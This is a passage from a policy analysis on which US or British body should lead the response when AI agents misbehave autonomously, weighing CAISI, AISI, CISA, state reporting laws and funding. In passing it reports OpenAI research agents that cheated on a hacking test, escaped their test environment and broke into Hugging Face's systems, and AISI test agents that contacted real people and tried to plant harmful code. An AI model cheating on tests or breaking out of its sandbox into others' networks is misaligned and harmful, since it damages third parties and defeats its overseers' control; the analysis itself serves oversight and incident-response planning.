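On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All three are tasks for the companies. Better controls might have prevented some of the summer's incidents, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's teams were not sharing their warnings. But an accord on these subjects does not establish which official a company should call at night or what that official should do next.

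Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its heads are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks are also members. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the task force has four leaders and that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

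Trump announced that the task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, as quoted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). That is a different job from responding to incidents, though the group has members senior enough to settle a dispute between agencies. CISA was missing from the announcement and, a month later, still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Of the three bodies that lead under PPD-41, only the intelligence director's office has a clear place in the new group, and it would have the least to do in a case like Hugging Face's.

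The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibilities. Whether these include leading the response to incidents is therefore still undecided.

### One set of October guidance

Press reports in October 2026 described federal guidance on AI agents so differently that they could seem to be about two documents. On 16 October, Johnson wrote about advice on securing test environments. On 20 October, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) covered how to respond to agents that had gone wrong. Between those dates, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarised ten practices and linked to the original on NIST's website.

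All three accounts describe the same document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. Johnson's quotations match its text word for word, and Townsend's report lists ten practices from the same three agencies in the same order. The document covers test security and incident response, and each reporter stressed a different one.

The guidance is the closest thing the United States has to a federal procedure for autonomous misbehaviour. Under it, developers should build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, practise using them in drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has affected them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had known whose agents it was dealing with. Johnson adds that executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.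 On-call staff made that decision at OpenAI on 27 June.

The three agencies wrote the guidance together. This suggests that they could cooperate in a real incident, but it does not make any of them the lead. The practices are voluntary, so a developer can ignore the one on notifying the government without breaking any rule.

### Where compulsory reports go

Some federal reporting duties apply to AI incidents, depending on who the victim is. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents on their own systems, including systems that contractors run. The legal definition of an incident covers violations of acceptable use policies as well as break-ins. An AI agent that forced its way into a Census Bureau database would clearly trigger the duty, but one that read public statistics, as OpenAI's agents did, probably would not.

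CIRCIA, a law that Congress passed in 2022, will similarly require private operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The rule that would bring this requirement into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Both reporting duties fall on the victim, which may not know that an AI system was involved.

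State laws put the duty to report on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to report. SB 53 does not empower the office or the attorney general to order a developer to halt a model.

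It is doubtful whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face break-in. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing the answers to a hacking test fell far short of that.

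Even if the duty applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, counting from the day it connected its agents with the break-in. It told the public on 21 July. The delay came from discovering what had happened, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time discovery takes. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which could give officials some idea of which unreleased models to worry about.

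New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within that time, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers. The department supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so its staff will be used to receiving urgent reports from companies, but not to reading an AI agent's logs.

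Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company's monitors were switched off during risky tests, as OpenAI's were, but an auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to be present when a system misbehaves.

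A developer could therefore have to report the same event to several states, each with its own form and definitions, but have no general duty to tell the federal government. The states might learn of an incident first, but the FBI and CISA are better placed to deal with victims across the country. The two agencies would depend on an emergency office in Sacramento or a financial regulator in New York to pass the report on.

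### Britain's lead department

The British government assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department, usually the one responsible for the subject in normal times. The environment department leads on flooding, for example, and the transport department on rail disasters. The lead department coordinates the others, and its minister answers to Parliament for the response. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, often chaired by the lead department's minister. The prime minister may take over in the most serious cases. The lead department comes close to owning the response in the full sense, and PPD-41 creates no comparable role.

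The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the natural lead for autonomous AI misbehaviour because it is responsible for AI policy and includes AISI, whose researchers know the frontier models and the companies that make them. A break-in would also involve the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Under categories it published in 2018, the NCSC typically leads the response to a highly significant cyber incident. In a national cyber emergency, ministers take strategic charge through COBR and the NCSC coordinates the work below them. The National Crime Agency usually handles the criminal investigation.

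Suppose an American developer's agent broke into a London hospital. The hospital would report an intrusion, and the NCSC would start handling it as a cyber incident. The health department would lead on cancelled operations and patient safety. DSIT would become the obvious lead only once someone established that an AI system had acted on its own, which took more than a week at Hugging Face. By then another department might have been running the response for days.

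Britain has had trouble of this kind before. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked up computers around the world, disrupted hospitals across England. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found later that year that the health department had a plan for cyber attacks but had not tested it locally. Because the health service had not rehearsed for a national attack, it was not immediately clear who should lead. A list of lead departments is evidently not enough unless those departments have practised. But Britain does at least have the Cabinet Office, whose job includes settling which department leads when that is unclear.

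AISI's own incident in July shows a problem with this system. If the harm had been worse, the natural department to lead the response would also have had to answer for its own staff causing the emergency. The Cabinet Office could have chosen another department, but much of the government's AI expertise would then have been outside the lead department.

DSIT's role as lead department also gives it no power to shut down a model. It could ask a developer to stop, and AISI's good relations with the large companies might make the request effective. In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Governments treat the act as a last resort and did not use these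 powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The regulations might cover a data centre in Britain, but they would not cover a model running in the United States.

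## Could an AI safety institute lead?

An AI safety institute is an obvious candidate because its staff study how models fail and already know the companies that build them, but neither the British nor the American institute can order a developer to do anything. Britain's AISI belongs to the department that would probably lead the British response anyway. CAISI, its American counterpart, does similar work on a much smaller budget and has no part in the federal scheme for cyber incidents.

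### Staff, money and computing power

CAISI is small but well regarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a widely held view that few offices in Washington have better technical people. Its staff include the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows 93 posts in 2026 for all of NIST's AI work, which includes more than CAISI. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer.

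Comparisons of CAISI's budget with that of AISI, its British counterpart, differ mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, includes it when putting CAISI's funding at about $15 million. In July CNAS put AISI's budget at about $88 million a year, nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation, or six times its funding with the loan. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure.

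AISI also has priority access to over $2 billion worth of national computing resources, according to CNAS. CAISI has nothing comparable. When the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of a CAISI that could do everything assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, it included less than $6 million a year for computing. The two figures are hard to compare because one is the value of shared machines and the other is a yearly expense. But investigators would need a lot of computing time to rerun something like the ExploitGym tests, in which many agents worked for days, and CAISI would probably have to borrow it from the developer under investigation.

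The White House's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts, according to NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million rather than $27 million. The new posts include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but none has incident response in its title. The money is for testing models and publishing the results.

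Some members of Congress want to go further and write CAISI into law through the AI Security and Innovation Act. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill in June. According to Transformer, its backers hoped for closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. The larger figure comes from the draft Great American AI Act, which had not been introduced when Transformer published its article.

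| Source of the figure | Amount a year | What it would mean for incident response |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2026 | $10 million | Written guidance, produced with other agencies |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Slightly more of CAISI's present work |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Too little to bring AI incident response into industry standards |
| White House request, 2027 | $27 million | More testing, but no posts labelled for response |
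| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | Enough for all of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Adds the job of licensing outside auditors |

The $26 million estimate may overstate the funding needed to produce documents, since NIST published the October guidance with NSA and CISA on less. Answering calls costs more than writing guidance. Keeping one specialist on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff. At the think tank's figure of roughly $350,000 for each technical employee, those five would cost more than a sixth of CAISI's appropriation, not counting the cost of investigations.

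### What the institutes get to see

CAISI depends on developers for access to their models. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and the tests as focused on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. That list does not include loss of control, although a test of hacking skill can reveal something about that risk.

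The full agreements do not appear to be public. When CAISI's predecessor announced the first two in August 2024, it described joint safety research and access to major new models before and after release, but did not mention any duty to report incidents. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web page section about the three newer agreements without explanation. A victim or another agency therefore cannot find out whether OpenAI has promised to call CAISI when an agent escapes.

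It is also difficult to judge how much testing CAISI has done. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than forty evaluations, but the site is a weak source and calls them all public. NIST expected to publish only four reports in 2027 without extra money, so most of the forty probably stayed private. Some work is still reaching the public through partners. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISSI is the abbreviation of the centre's new name.)

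AISI has a stronger record than CAISI. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CNAS notes that in July AISI published evaluations in which every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. The Hugging Face break-in began with cheating on a test, so this research is more relevant to AI systems misbehaving on their own than tests of what a model knows about chemistry.

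The American centre has had help from other agencies with secret work. In November 2024 its predecessor set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brought together specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and other bodies to test models for national security risks. Their help would be useful if an AI agent got into a weapons laboratory, where few AI researchers have the clearance to investigate. But the newer classified testing under Executive Order 14409 has a different group of organisers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists them as the NSA, the Defense Department, CISA and two White House officials. It lists NIST for a separate framework, under which companies would disclose their models.

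Developers have sometimes given private evaluators more access than a pre-release test requires. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. OpenAI also invited METR, but apparently not CAISI, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. These evaluators work by invitation, on terms they negotiate with the developer, and CAISI is in much the same position even though it is part of a government.

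Even a generous testing agreement could miss the models that matter most in an incident. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test timed to its release would never have happened. CNAS found no government oversight of the capabilities of models that companies use only internally. In early 2026, these models were about two months ahead of public ones. CNAS recommended extending the framework under Executive Order 14409 to cover them. That would at least let officials know which models exist before one of them gets into another organization's network.

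### No power to demand or to stop

The British government's November 2023 founding paper for AISI states that the institute is not a regulator. CAISI's current mandate comes from a June 2025 statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Neither document gives either body the right to demand an incident report, enter a company's premises or halt a model. Executive Order 14409 did not change this. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system.

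The US government blocked two models in 2026, but CAISI played only a minor part in the decision. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

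CAISI and the officials who run export controls work for the same department, so a warning from CAISI could in principle lead to an export control order within hours. But nobody has a duty to act on such a warning. Export controls are also poorly suited to containing an agent, because they restrict who may receive a technology and would not obviously stop a test that a company is running on its own computers in California.

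The White House has started to ask for reports, but through another channel. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the president's new task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The warning may have some influence on companies that want the president's goodwill, but it is weaker than a legal duty with a deadline and a penalty.

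### Two bills on reporting

H.R. 9333 would bring reports of AI flaws to NIST, CAISI's parent body. According to the summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would consult CISA and set up a voluntary programme to collect and track AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The bill also provides for common definitions and a national database.

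This would be most useful for near-misses, such as the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. If several developers had reported similar behaviour, NIST could have warned all of them to check their test environments. At NIST's May workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University argued for a federal database with compulsory disclosure and confidential reporting, according to the programme, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. H.R. 9333 would create the database without requiring disclosure, so a company worried about legal risk or its share price could stay silent.

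The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, is stricter. CNAS describes it as a mandatory disclosure requirement for significant AI risks and incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June without cosponsors, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

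Whoever receives mandatory reports will need staff who can understand them. CAISI would be a sensible recipient for a developer's technical account of why an agent left its test environment. But it would be poorly placed to take the first call about an agent still moving through a hospital's network, unless it had staff on duty at all hours and a fast way to alert the FBI and CISA. A law could solve this by requiring that one report go to all three at once, which would also spare the developer from deciding whether it was reporting a crime, a security breach or a research finding.

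### Testers on an emergency call

Both institutes do most of their work before a model's release, on a timetable agreed with the developer. Neither is known to keep an operations centre that answers outside calls day and night. If CAISI had heard about OpenAI's security alert on 27 June, its staff would have been well placed to ask why an agent taking a hacking test was behaving oddly, and whether it might look for another way out. But they would have had no right to see the logs and no team on shift to read them. If they had advised OpenAI to stop the test, its on-call staff could have continued it anyway.

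The speakers at NIST's workshop on 14 May explained why model specialists still need a place in the response. According to the NIST programme, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual stages of incident response still apply to AI agents, but that each has a weak point:

- Responders may have to look for warning signs in a model's reasoning.
- Cutting off part of a network may not contain an agent that holds valid permissions, so they have to restrict what it is authorised to do.
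- Recovery has to leave evidence that the system is under proper control, as well as repaired software.
- Investigators may be unable to reproduce the behaviour unless somebody recorded the right conditions beforehand.

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services took a similar view. He described AI incident response as an established discipline applied to new kinds of equipment, but said recovery depends on machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in a response. CAISI's staff might likewise understand a model very well but not know how to preserve evidence or what to tell a hospital manager during an incident. Joint exercises with CISA would help, and would cost much less than building a second emergency service inside NIST.

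The workshop also included a panel on who is responsible for AI agents. One panellist was Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, which was dealing with OpenAI's agents two months later.

Since Raunak and Cihon proposed their two workstreams that day, the main public result relevant to autonomous misbehaviour has been the October guidance with NSA and CISA. It made good progress on definitions and on what developers should prepare, but it did not set up a contact point at CAISI or give CAISI a task during an incident. NIST is good at writing guidance, which is slow work that depends on agreement. Japan's AI safety institute has also written an incident response guide, which suggests that such bodies are better suited to writing guidance than to running responses.

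*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, separates leadership on AI risks from incident response. It recommends making CAISI the lead federal agency for AI risks, with enough funding for the role. For incident response, it recommends updating CISA's playbooks with help from AI companies, holding regular exercises, and setting up a way to review incidents afterwards. A lead agency for risks can keep the government informed about what models can do without directing the response to an incident.

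The division is sound, but the summer's incidents have made it harder to separate the two jobs. If only network specialists run the federal response, they could misread a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. CAISI's knowledge has to reach the decision-maker while the agent is still running, so somebody has to call the centre early and take its answer seriously.

### Would enforcement powers drive developers away?

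Giving CAISI the powers it lacks could make it a plausible lead. The usual objection is that the institutes depend on trust. A company might hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, or to let its engineers speak freely, if the same officials could fine it the next week. AISI's record partly supports this objection, since developers have given it early access and published the weaknesses it found, even though it has no power over them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company probably wouldn't do that for an agency it expected to punish it, although it might also prefer a friendly testing centre to a strict regulator.

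As far as the public record shows, this trust produced little information in July. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI, yet neither company's account of the break-in mentions a call to the centre. A company with good relations may be willing to discuss its models but still be slow to discuss its mistakes, particularly before it has identified them.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable offer a small test of the argument. CAISI's own department imposed them, and Transformer reports that the centre continued to test frontier models afterwards. This suggests that developers can tolerate a testing centre in a department that has the power to restrict them. But the companies may have felt they had little choice, and a few months is not long enough to know how frank they will be in future.

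A better arrangement would give a separate authority the power to demand logs and order a halt, with a duty to ask CAISI for advice and to explain why if it ignored that advice. CAISI could then stay on good terms with engineers while its findings carried more weight than they do now. The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI partway towards a regulatory role by having it license the organisations that audit AI companies. The Act would require large developers to have an auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations, so it would add little during an emergency.

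The present administration seems unlikely to grant stronger powers in any case. When it announced its voluntary accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised its preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### A mission that changes with the government

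The American institute has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI and turned it more towards national security and foreign models. The current name came with the "Super Intelligence" campaign in autumn 2026. Britain's AISI also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, but it has been more stable since.

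CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its staff. According to Transformer, the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and that the head of NIST was filling in.

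In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was still not publishing in November. The pause undercuts the administration's own budget request, in which NIST promised to increase published evaluations from four to eight if Congress approved the extra money. Not publishing would also be a serious weakness in a lead agency, which has to warn other developers and give the public an independent account of the incident.

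Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that direct access to the president's staff could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because quick access to the White House would help CAISI get a model stopped in an emergency but would also make it easier for a well-connected company to get the model restarted.

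Writing CAISI into law would help with some of this. A statute could fix its duties, give its budget a little protection and require it to publish an account of each serious incident. It would not stop a president from choosing a weak director. The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to take CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth may conflict with telling a leading company to stop a profitable project. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with dangerous technology. But a move would take time and could unsettle a small team that already has an acting director.

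AISI manages without a statute because it is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties would help in an incident, though they depend partly on particular people staying in their jobs. Britain also has less need for the institute to lead, because the technology department can run the response with AISI's advice.

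### When the institute is the operator

An AI safety institute will also sometimes cause incidents itself, because testing dangerous abilities means running dangerous agents. In AISI's test in July, agents contacted real people and tried to plant harmful code. If the institute led the response, it would have to judge how serious its own mistake was and decide when its tests could restart. OpenAI was in the same position on 7 July and made the wrong decision.

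This is a reason for caution about any operator that investigates itself, including the NSA or CISA if they ran agents that escaped their control. AISI could still advise on other organizations' incidents. Its staff acted quickly once they received the alert, and they now have practical experience that most officials lack. But the institute needs a substitute, named in advance, with the authority to take over whenever its own systems are involved.

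In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could do part of that job, and an outside evaluator such as METR could review the incident afterwards. CAISI would have more trouble finding a substitute. If one of its test agents broke into a company, the FBI and CISA could work with the victim, but few federal offices outside the intelligence agencies could check CAISI's explanation of what the model had done.

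## Could the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead?

CISA can do much of the emergency work that CAISI cannot. Its staff take reports of break-ins at any hour, help victims remove intruders and warn other likely targets. A hospital that found an AI agent on its servers would do well to call CISA first. But CISA has almost no power over the company behind the agent, and there is little public evidence that it could work out why a model misbehaved. It has also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA's parent department order developers to shut models down, though as worded, it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

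### Help for companies, orders for agencies

When a company reports an intrusion, CISA's duty staff judge how serious it is and offer help. If the company accepts, specialists examine its systems, look for what the intruder left behind and advise on removing it. CISA also passes technical details, but not the victim's name, to other organisations that the same intruder might attack. A private company can refuse any of this or ignore the advice.

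CISA has experience warning victims who do not know anything is wrong. It runs a scheme that alerts organisations when criminals appear to be preparing a ransomware attack, in which attackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Anthropic would have benefited from that kind of help in July. But David Stern, the main person behind the scheme, is one of several important officials who have left the agency, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

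CISA has the most power over the government's own networks, because it can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used such a directive to make agencies remove software from the Russian company Kaspersky. CISA used another in December 2020 to make them disconnect the compromised SolarWinds products. If an AI agent misbehaved in several civilian departments at once, CISA could order all of them to cut it off the same day. These directives do not bind the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or private companies, so CISA could not use one to make a company such as OpenAI stop its own agents.

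CISA has only a narrow power to demand information from companies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers for the identity of a customer whose critical infrastructure equipment has a security flaw, so that it can warn the owner. Such a subpoena would get CISA a name and a phone number, but not an AI agent's logs or a record of the model's reasoning.

### A reporting rule still under review

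CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reporting, will give CISA more information about incidents once it takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reports that the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November.

CISA held town halls on the rule in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, by the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), treats them as a possible guide to the final version. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the White House has often cleared rules within a few weeks at this stage. But the text is not public, so companies don't yet know exactly which of them must report or what will count as an incident.

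The 72-hour deadline will start when a company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. The company does not need to know who was responsible, which suits AI incidents well. Hugging Face, for example, detected an intruder several days before anyone identified it as OpenAI's models. If a covered company fails to report, the law lets CISA subpoena the information and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena.

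A developer might also have to report, but as the victim of an intrusion. Under the 2024 proposal, many large technology companies would count as part of critical infrastructure. OpenAI might then have had to report that an intruder had taken control of one of its research clusters, even though the intruder was a group of its own agents. The law creates no separate duty to report for a company whose system has broken into somebody else's.

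CISA's new online reporting form, announced on 9 November, also suits ordinary intrusions best. Victims state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and describe what happened using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of adversary behaviour. The form could adequately record how OpenAI's agents stole credentials and moved between servers, and Hugging Face could correctly have chosen "hacking techniques". But none of the four categories would show that the attacker was an AI agent nobody had instructed to attack. CISA could easily add a question about that, and the answer would help staff decide when to call CAISI.

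CISA expects the more detailed answers to help it connect reports that would otherwise look like separate incidents. In a case like Hugging Face's, it can do so only if both the victim and the developer report, and for now neither has to.

### Exercises about attacks on AI

CISA started preparing for AI incidents early, but mainly for attacks on AI systems. In June 2024 it held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. An executive from the security company Palo Alto Networks said the exercise would "simulate the compromise of a critical AI system". CISA listed OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI, the NSA and the intelligence director's office among the participants, but not NIST or the institute that later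 became CAISI.

The first exercise was useful for building contacts. OpenAI's head of security at the time praised it, and his team would have met many of the officials they might later need to call. But two years later, OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face incident mentioned no government agency. Evidently, either the four-hour exercise did not make calling CISA a habit, or OpenAI's staff did not regard the early alerts as the kind of event they had rehearsed.

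CISA ran both of its 2024 exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and other governments. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises were meant to gather information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" and find better ways for companies and government to work together. The lessons went into the JCDC's AI playbook, which CISA (2025) published that January. Under the playbook, partners share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. It explains how they can do so, which legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information.

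Those protections depend partly on a 2015 law that shields companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. The law expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Such short extensions are a poor basis for emergency cooperation, because a developer's lawyers would want to know whether the law was in force before letting engineers send an agent's logs to CISA, and they might not have an answer the same day.

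### The victim's side and the model's side

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident in nearly the same words as Raunak and Cihon's category "AI under attack", so it covers events that endanger an AI system or something that depends on it. Hugging Face might have qualified as a victim, because the agents broke into systems it uses to host AI models. A hospital's patient database probably would not qualify as an AI system, but CISA would help the hospital as it would after any break-in.

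The definition does not cover cases where the model itself is the cause. Nobody had hijacked OpenAI's agents or tampered with their training, so from a security point of view they were working normally when they attacked another company. If CISA followed the playbook, it could help Hugging Face lock the agents out, but it would have no procedure for asking OpenAI what they were trying to do, whether other copies were running, or whether the next version would behave the same way.

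CISA came closer to addressing the problem on 1 May 2026, when it published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) lists "emergent behaviors", meaning behaviour that nobody designed into the system, among the risks of AI agents. It also lists accountability gaps and privilege escalation, in which an agent or an intruder gains more access than it should have. The guidance recommends limiting what an agent can access, checking its identity and permissions, and monitoring it continuously.

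This is sound advice for an organisation about to install somebody else's agent. It would have helped Hugging Face less, since the company had not adopted OpenAI's agents and could not limit their permissions. It was also about prevention, and was published two months before the break-in. CISA did not advise on what to do after an agent has misbehaved until the October guidance.

CISA's mission would also be a poor fit for some kinds of misbehaviour. If a trading agent used valid credentials to make payments its owner had not approved, a bank regulator could help more than a network specialist. The people who ran the German wiki needed somebody to trace the unwelcome editors to OpenAI and get them withdrawn. CISA might have helped with the tracing, but a small foreign website falls well outside the American critical infrastructure it exists to protect.

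### A smaller agency

By June 2025, CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). That implies a fall from a little over 3,000 employees to a little over 2,000. One early plan would have cut more, some 1,300 people, including about half the full-time staff, according to a source quoted in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). In August 2026, Greig still put the departures at nearly 1,000.

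The people who run CISA say the administration now wants to rebuild it. In June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to fill about 600 jobs, saying that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September. They would replace about a quarter of the people who left. But the president's budget request for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more posts and cut over $700 million. Unless Congress rejects the request, CISA could lose more posts than Mullin has promised to fill.

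In a letter of 20 August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine the effect of the cuts. They cited companies and local officials who had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support". The letter came from the opposition, and the auditors had not yet decided whether to take up the request. But Mullin's own estimate of the shortage is hardly more favorable.

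CISA has also lacked a permanent director for almost all of this period. In November 2026, after the post had been vacant for nearly 22 months, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analysis company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). An acting director can run an emergency response, but is in a weaker position when telling a large AI company, or a cabinet member who favours it, that a model must stay switched off.

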